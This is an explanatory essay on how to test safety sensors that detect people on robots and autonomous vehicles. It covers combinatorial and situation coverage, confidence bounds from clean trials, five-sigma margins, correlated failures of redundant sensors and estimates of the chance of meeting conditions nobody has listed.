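Natural trials are slow to produce rare conditions. At eight scheduled runs a day, 250 days a year, a condition present 0.5% of the time would appear in about 10 of 2,000 runs each year. Two such conditions, if independent, would coincide in one run every 20 years on average. Using weather to trigger runs can improve these odds, but only if the conditions last long enough for a run.

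However, many conditions are correlated, which is the best argument for testing outdoors. Fog, dew and low sun often occur together in the early morning, and dry harvest weather brings both heat and dust. An outdoor stand tests these combinations without planning, while a laboratory may only ever test each condition separately.

Meltebrink and colleagues acknowledge that one year will not bring every kind of extreme weather. They propose continuing the outdoor trials or moving the test stand into a chamber to create rare conditions and repeat measurements. Using both seems sensible because testers can investigate outdoor failures in the chamber. If the lidar fails on a foggy morning with a wet window, they can reproduce the fog and the wet window separately and then together to find out whether it takes both to cause the failure.

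Software updates also complicate long trials, because a new version may behave differently in the same fog. Meltebrink and colleagues suggest also storing the sensors' raw data. Developers could then run the new version on last year's recordings instead of waiting another year for the same weather.

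## How coverage of conditions is judged

To judge coverage, engineers have to check whether they tested each condition on their list, tested the conditions in combination, and tested each one often enough to trust the result. The Osnabrück farm trials collected more than 6,000 measurements per sensor, but even that many can leave some conditions poorly covered if most come from ordinary dry days.

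A checklist shows only whether each condition appeared at all. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) suggest that a test set could aim to include every entry in the CV-HAZOP checklist, but add that the number of combinations then explodes.

Carmakers often cite the distance their software has driven in simulation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this figure weak evidence of safety on its own. That seems right, since a million kilometres on sunny motorways may include no pedestrian in fog. It also argues that autonomous vehicles have no meaningful coverage criteria. This is fair for open roads but too pessimistic for a robot in a single hall, where a team can list most of the conditions that matter.

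### Covering pairs of conditions

If a team lists ten factors that could affect a robot's camera, such as light, sensor temperature, clothing and background, and chooses four levels for each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

Pairwise testing only requires every pair of levels to appear in at least one test. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of levels, such as a hot sensor with a dark coat, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests, and 28 are enough.

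The team can build the set of 28 from a standard design of 16 tests that covers all pairs among five factors. Each of the other five factors copies a different one of the first five, so the only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Twelve more tests cover these pairs by setting the first five factors to one level and the other five to another.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given number of values that appear in a test set. Impossible combinations, such as snow at 30 °C, are not valid. The table compares several ways of testing the ten factors, assuming every combination is possible.

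| Set of tests | Number of tests | Pairs covered | Three-way combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor changed at a time | 31 | 44% | 16% |
| Pairwise design | 28 | 100% | At most 44% |
| Random choice | 28 | About 84% | About 36% |
| Random choice | 100 | About 99.8% | About 79% |
| Every combination | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |

Changing one factor at a time from a standard set-up takes more tests than the pairwise design and covers fewer than half the pairs. A pairwise design would also test the hot camera with a grey sphere, a combination missing from the minimum tests in the IEC stereo specification.

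Pairwise tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a hot camera, dim light and a dark coat. The ten factors have 7,680 three-way combinations, and each test covers 120 of them, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360.

Detection failures may need even more conditions than that. In the earlier farm example, the lidar missed a person only when wet clothing and a dirty window, each of which halved the echo, occurred together. If the echo had started at ten times the minimum instead of three, hiding the person would have taken four such conditions, and tests that covered every three-way combination could have missed the failure.

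### Choosing factors and levels

Light and temperature vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into levels before they can count how many have been tested. A team that defines "dark" as 100 lux can report full coverage without testing a street at 5 lux, where the camera receives a twentieth of the light.

How testers define the factors also changes what the tests guarantee. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about images, compares treating a disturbance's type and strength as one factor with treating them as two. If a robot's testers treat them as two, pairwise tests must include strong glare, glare with a dark coat, and some strong disturbance with a dark coat, but not necessarily strong glare with a dark coat. Merging four types and four strengths into one factor with 16 levels would guarantee that combination, but pairing each level with four kinds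 of clothing would take at least 64 tests.

Two teams can therefore both report 100% pairwise coverage after testing quite different things.

### Does better coverage find more faults?

The case for testing small combinations of conditions comes mainly from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures. It argues that the approach also suits neural networks, because a network may be sensitive to a particular combination, such as the type and colour of a vehicle together with the colour of a pedestrian's trousers.

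*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found much less benefit in software that controls trains. Tests of all two-way combinations found 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. The timing of inputs matters in such software, but a plain list of combinations does not include timing. The same could be true of a detector that tracks people from image to image.

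Researchers have also applied combinatorial coverage to perception. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that ranked the factors affecting a lane detector and then generated tests to cover their combinations. Such tests reveal failures, but a study has to compare them with random tests that took equal effort to show that coverage helped.

Situation coverage is the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) compared testing guided by this measure with random testing. They divided each of three distances on a simulated road map, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, into six levels, giving 216 kinds of situation. Both methods generated maps at random and had the same computing time, but the coverage-guided method ran only maps that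 contained a kind of situation not yet tested, while the random method ran every map.

They then switched on seven faults in the car's software one at a time. One fault halved the range at which the car detected road markings, and another made it look for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking.

| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | About 80% | 36% |
| Faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
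| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that exposed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |

Covering more than twice as many situations made little difference overall to how often runs found faults. It helped most with the two overtaking faults, raising the share of runs that found them by 16 percentage points. In another experiment, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault.

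The faults were probably too easy to trigger for a fair comparison. Hawkins and Alexander had inserted 20 faults and picked seven that were simple to trigger, because about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no inserted fault. A rare fault that needs several conditions at once would be a better test of coverage.

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tried the same idea in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, and again found that random tests revealed about as many faults as coverage-based tests. The paper still favours the coverage method because that method repeats each situation about equally often, making the failure rate for each one more reliable.

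These results are less surprising given the earlier table, where 100 random tests cover almost every pair. Random testing works well when each level is about equally likely and tests are quick to run, as in a simulator. On a farm or a road, some levels are rare and each test takes longer, so planning should help more. But neither study measured missed people under difficult light or heat, and I know of no good evidence that coverage-guided tests find more failures of that kind. A high coverage score is therefore weak evidence that a sensor is safe, though a low score is still a good reason to add tests.

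*M³-Test* makes a similar point, citing work on neural networks, where tests that activate more of a network's internal units do not necessarily find more defects. It judges a set of tests by the failures they expose.

### How much a clean result proves

If a sensor misses people at a rate *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this probability is still 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate:

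*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n*

Under the rule of three, testers who see no misses in 300 trials can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no misses. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

If a system passes all 28 pairwise tests once, its average miss rate across those tests could therefore still be as high as about 10%. Each level appears in only seven of the tests, so the evidence about any one level is much weaker. After seven passes with a hot sensor, the miss rate in that condition could still be up to 35%, and after a single pass for a pair of levels, the miss rate for that pair could be up to 95%.

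Running each of the 28 tests 300 times would give every pair at least 300 trials. At five minutes each, the 8,400 trials would take about a month of non-stop work, which a factory could manage with a motorised dummy. The testers would still have to vary the dummy's position and posture, because repeating the same test adds little new information.

The trials have to be independent, and images from one recording are not. A camera that takes ten images a second and detects the same person for 30 seconds produces 300 detections of one person in one place. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) add in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that developers often record at the same locations several times. Each detection map from Osnabrück has up to 25,000 points but comes from a single run, so it is closer to one trial of that day's weather than to 25,000.

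Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They take 250 million kilometres as a lower bound on the distance driven in Germany per fatal accident caused by a human driver. Counting one independent image every ten metres gives 25 billion images per accident. The rule of three triples this number. They then multiply it by ten because they expect people to demand that robots be at least ten times safer, and double the result because perception should account for at most half of the risk.

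The most favourable estimate is 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Some of the factors in the estimate are acknowledged guesses, but even a number 100 times smaller would be impractical.

### Five standard deviations

The IEC stereo specification requires a far lower miss rate than 300 trials could demonstrate. The camera must detect the test piece with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about three misses in ten million. Suppliers can derive this figure from the accuracy of the camera's distance measurements, without counting misses.

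Consider a sphere exactly on the edge of the detection zone. The measured distances scatter around the true one, so the camera would place the sphere outside the zone half the time. The supplier therefore adds a margin, called the tolerance zone, and the camera also stops the machine for anything it measures there. If the errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation *σ*, and the margin is 5*σ* wide, the probability of detection is

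*P = Φ(5) = 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷*

where *Φ* gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its centre.

Testers can estimate *σ* by measuring the distance to the grey sphere 1,000 times. They place the sphere at the camera's maximum distance, in the corner of the image and at least 50 cm in front of a grey background. If *σ* is 2 cm, the margin is 10 cm. If the average measured distance is also 5 cm too long, the supplier adds another 5 cm to the margin for that constant error.

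A thousand measurements are enough to estimate *σ* to within a few per cent. An estimate 4% too low would raise the probability of a miss only from about 3 to 8 in ten million. But a thousand measurements cannot show that the errors follow a bell curve as far as five standard deviations from the centre, where only about one measurement in 3.5 million should fall.

Proving the required miss rate directly would take about ten million trials without a miss, or more than three years at one trial every ten seconds. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a miss would limit the miss rate only to 0.3%, about 10,000 times the required figure. Showing with fewer trials that the requirement is met therefore depends on assuming a bell curve.

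Errors from wrong stereo matches do not follow a bell curve. In the earlier example with the striped jacket, one wrong match changed the person's measured distance from 2 metres to 4. Suppose the camera makes such an error with the sphere once in 10,000 measurements. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 measurements include none, in which case the supplier would still find a *σ* of 2 cm and calculate three misses in ten million. The real rate would be almost 350 times higher.

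The specification's annex states that the probability assumes a bell curve and concerns measurement accuracy, not faults. Repeating patterns have a separate test. Five standard deviations are a sensible basis for choosing a margin, but the probability is not the share of people the camera will miss.

### When a target holds in one condition and not in another

A detector that meets its target in clear weather may miss it in rain. Patel and Jung tested how far lidar results from one condition carry over to others in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026). They measured false detections of cars rather than missed people, but the same statistics apply to both.

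Their detector combines four neural networks trained separately. When the networks' estimates of a car's position differ, or their confidence that the car exists is low, the software treats the detection as uncertain and rejects it if the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those accepted, for example to 1%, averaged over frames (complete lidar pictures of the scene).

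They chose a threshold in one condition, such as clear weather or short distance, then used it unchanged in another, such as rain or long distance. A statistical test gave one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| Applicable | The detector meets the target in the new condition |
| Not applicable | The detector exceeds the limit in the new condition |
| Not determined | There is too little evidence for either conclusion |

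The verdicts depended on what counted as one independent trial. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as a trial, 168 of 240 results were either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted each whole recording as a trial, only 5 were, all of them "applicable" at a loose limit of 10%. The 240 results also include five random divisions of the same data, so they are not 240 separate experiments.

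Counting recordings is sounder than counting frames, because frames half a second apart show nearly the same cars from nearly the same place. To show that a detector meets a 1% limit, the method needs at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong detection to choose the threshold, and another 368 to test it. The second number is larger because the test allows a smaller probability of error. The part of nuScenes, one of the best-known public driving datasets, used in the study has 150 recordings. That is too few to establish a 1% limit in any condition, and only 24 of them show rain in daylight.

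The results by frame are still useful as warnings. On KITTI, before the software rejected the uncertain ones, 34% of all detections nearer than about 35 metres were wrong, as were 76% of those farther away. On nuScenes, with a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit in clear weather, 9% of accepted detections were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reveal the higher error rate. The rainy recordings come from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

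Every threshold that still met the 1% limit in a new condition discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reports nothing makes no false detections, so a detector can meet this kind of target by missing objects. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects, which is the more important target for a machine that has to stop for people.

### Averages that hide a dangerous condition

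Suppose a sensor misses 0.1% of people in easy conditions, which make up 95% of cases, and 20% in difficult ones, which make up the other 5%. Its average miss rate is

*0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.011, or 1.1%*

This sensor would meet a requirement to miss no more than 2% of people on average, although it misses one person in five in fog. The average also changes with the weather, so the same sensor would miss 2.1% of people on a site where fog is twice as common.

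For this reason, Kuwajima and colleagues propose a separate requirement for each condition, so good results on fine days cannot make up for poor ones on rainy nights. In their illustration, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The system has to classify 90% of pedestrians correctly by day and 85% at night. These percentages are only examples, and the required accuracies are far too low for a safety function.

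Engineers also have to ask whether people tend to be present when conditions are bad. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 requires them to account for this kind of dependence. If there is fog 2% of the time and a worker near the machine 10% of the time, the two would coincide 0.2% of the time if they were independent. But if the workers always start at dawn, when fog is most common, the true figure could be several times higher.

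### Two sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor seems to solve much of the problem. If each sensor misses 1.1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person about 0.012% of the time, or once in 8,300 cases.

Now suppose that both behave like the sensor above and find the same conditions difficult. Within each condition their misses are independent, but across all cases they are not:

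| | Share of cases | Each sensor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conditions | 95% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Difficult conditions | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| All cases | 100% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Both sensors now miss the same person once in 500 cases, about 17 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Almost all of these joint misses happen in the difficult conditions. A team that tested each sensor thoroughly but separately, then multiplied the two average miss rates, would underestimate how often both sensors fail together.

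Gottschalk and colleagues express the effect with a correlation *ρ* between the two sensors' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each sensor fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately

*ρp + p²*

In the example above, the first term is about 16 times the second although *ρ* is only 0.17, so a weak correlation can cancel most of the benefit of a second sensor.

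Pairs of simple neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs had a correlation above 0.7 when both networks learned from the same images. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while changing the networks' structure made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would correct only about 40% of the first one's errors.

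These were toy tasks in which both networks received the same image. In another experiment, the networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. This further reduced the correlation between their errors, but not enough to treat them as independent. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to a camera paired with lidar or radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit.

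*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues the opposite, that errors from different sensors are close to independent. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which hardly affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object while lidar may detect one that isn't there.

This argument is convincing for a camera and a radar in low sun. It is weaker for a camera and a lidar, because fog also reduces the lidar's echo from a person, so both sensors can miss someone at once. A dark coat at night may be worse, since it gives the camera little contrast and can reflect little of the lidar's light. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists stationary objects as something both radar and lidar may have difficulty detecting, and recommends modelling how such common causes affect each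 sensor instead of multiplying the sensors' failure rates.

Some shared causes are inside the machine. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that delays or freezes data before the system combines it. It also describes calibration errors that shift one sensor's view relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Hot weather could plausibly cause both such a shift and camera noise.

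Proving that two sensors are independent takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose the two sensors are allowed to miss the same person at most once in a million cases. Proving this directly takes about three million trials. If the sensors were independent, each would have to miss fewer than one person in 1,000, and fewer than 4,000 trials per sensor could show that. But according to Gottschalk and colleagues, showing that the correlation between the sensors is low enough would again take roughly three million trials.

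Testing both sensors together in the conditions where both are most likely to fail takes fewer trials. In the example, both sensors would miss the person in about 12 of 300 joint trials in difficult conditions, but probably in none of 300 trials chosen at random from all cases.

### Conditions nobody has listed

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers have to evaluate known scenarios explicitly. They also have to use statistical testing to show that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", a criterion quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Reflective workwear was probably an unknown hazardous condition for most carmakers until testers ran trials with a dummy wearing it.

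Nobody can count conditions they have never met, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. As *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) explains, the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet seen is about

*P ≈ f₁ / n*

where *n* is the number of observations and *f₁* the number of kinds seen exactly once.

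For example, a farm robot records 1,000 encounters with people and sorts each by light, weather, clothing and background. If 60 combinations occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be a new combination is about 6%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded encounter in turn as if it were the next one. For 60 of the 1,000, the combination does not appear among the other 999, so it would have been new.

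*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the likely error as at most of the order of 1/√*n*, or about three percentage points here. The estimate is therefore precise enough to distinguish 6% from 30%, but not to prove that unseen conditions make up less than 0.1% of encounters.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. If the robot's team sorted encounters only into day and night, no combination would occur just once, and the formula would give zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of recordings in states with too few examples rose each time, although the data stayed the same.

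With a still finer division, about 95% of the recordings fell into states with fewer than five examples. This matters only if such small differences affect the system. For a person detector, engineers should divide conditions where they expect detection to change, which again requires them to know the detector's weaknesses.

The formula assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later use. Both assumptions can easily fail:

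- If the robot counts 20 images of the same foggy encounter, fog no longer appears just once, and the estimate comes out too low.
- If the team stages a few runs in rare conditions, those runs no longer reflect how often the conditions occur. Willers and colleagues warn that adding rare situations to test data on purpose undermines conclusions about performance in general.
- If the robot moves to another farm or works through the winter, the old estimate may not apply.
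- If nobody records what people wear, a new kind of clothing will never count as new.

Teams still need staged tests because natural recordings contain too few examples of each rare condition to measure its miss rate. The simplest solution is to keep two datasets. An unaltered sample from normal work shows how common each condition is and how many conditions remain unseen. A second set, with many staged cases, shows how well the sensor performs in each condition.

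*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) follows objectives from the European aviation regulator EASA and uses a single set of simulated near-collisions between aircraft. It first checks whether the data represent the intended operating conditions, then whether the necessary combinations are present. The order matters because adding data to make the set representative changes which combinations it contains.

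Engineers can also work out in advance how much to record. By the rule of three again, a condition that occurs in 1% of encounters has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 encounters. Collecting all of 100 equally common conditions with the same confidence takes about 750 encounters. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to estimate which categories of traffic scenario a dataset of a given size should already contain. Recording a condition once is not enough to estimate how often the sensor fails in it.

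The calculation is much less encouraging when danger comes from a very large number of very rare conditions. Suppose 10,000 hazardous conditions each occur once in a million encounters, so that together they affect 1% of encounters. After 100,000 encounters, a team would have met only about 950 of them. Fixing all of those would only reduce the share of encounters at risk from 1% to 0.9%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards before release may be economically infeasible in such a case, and describes monitoring vehicles in the field as essential.
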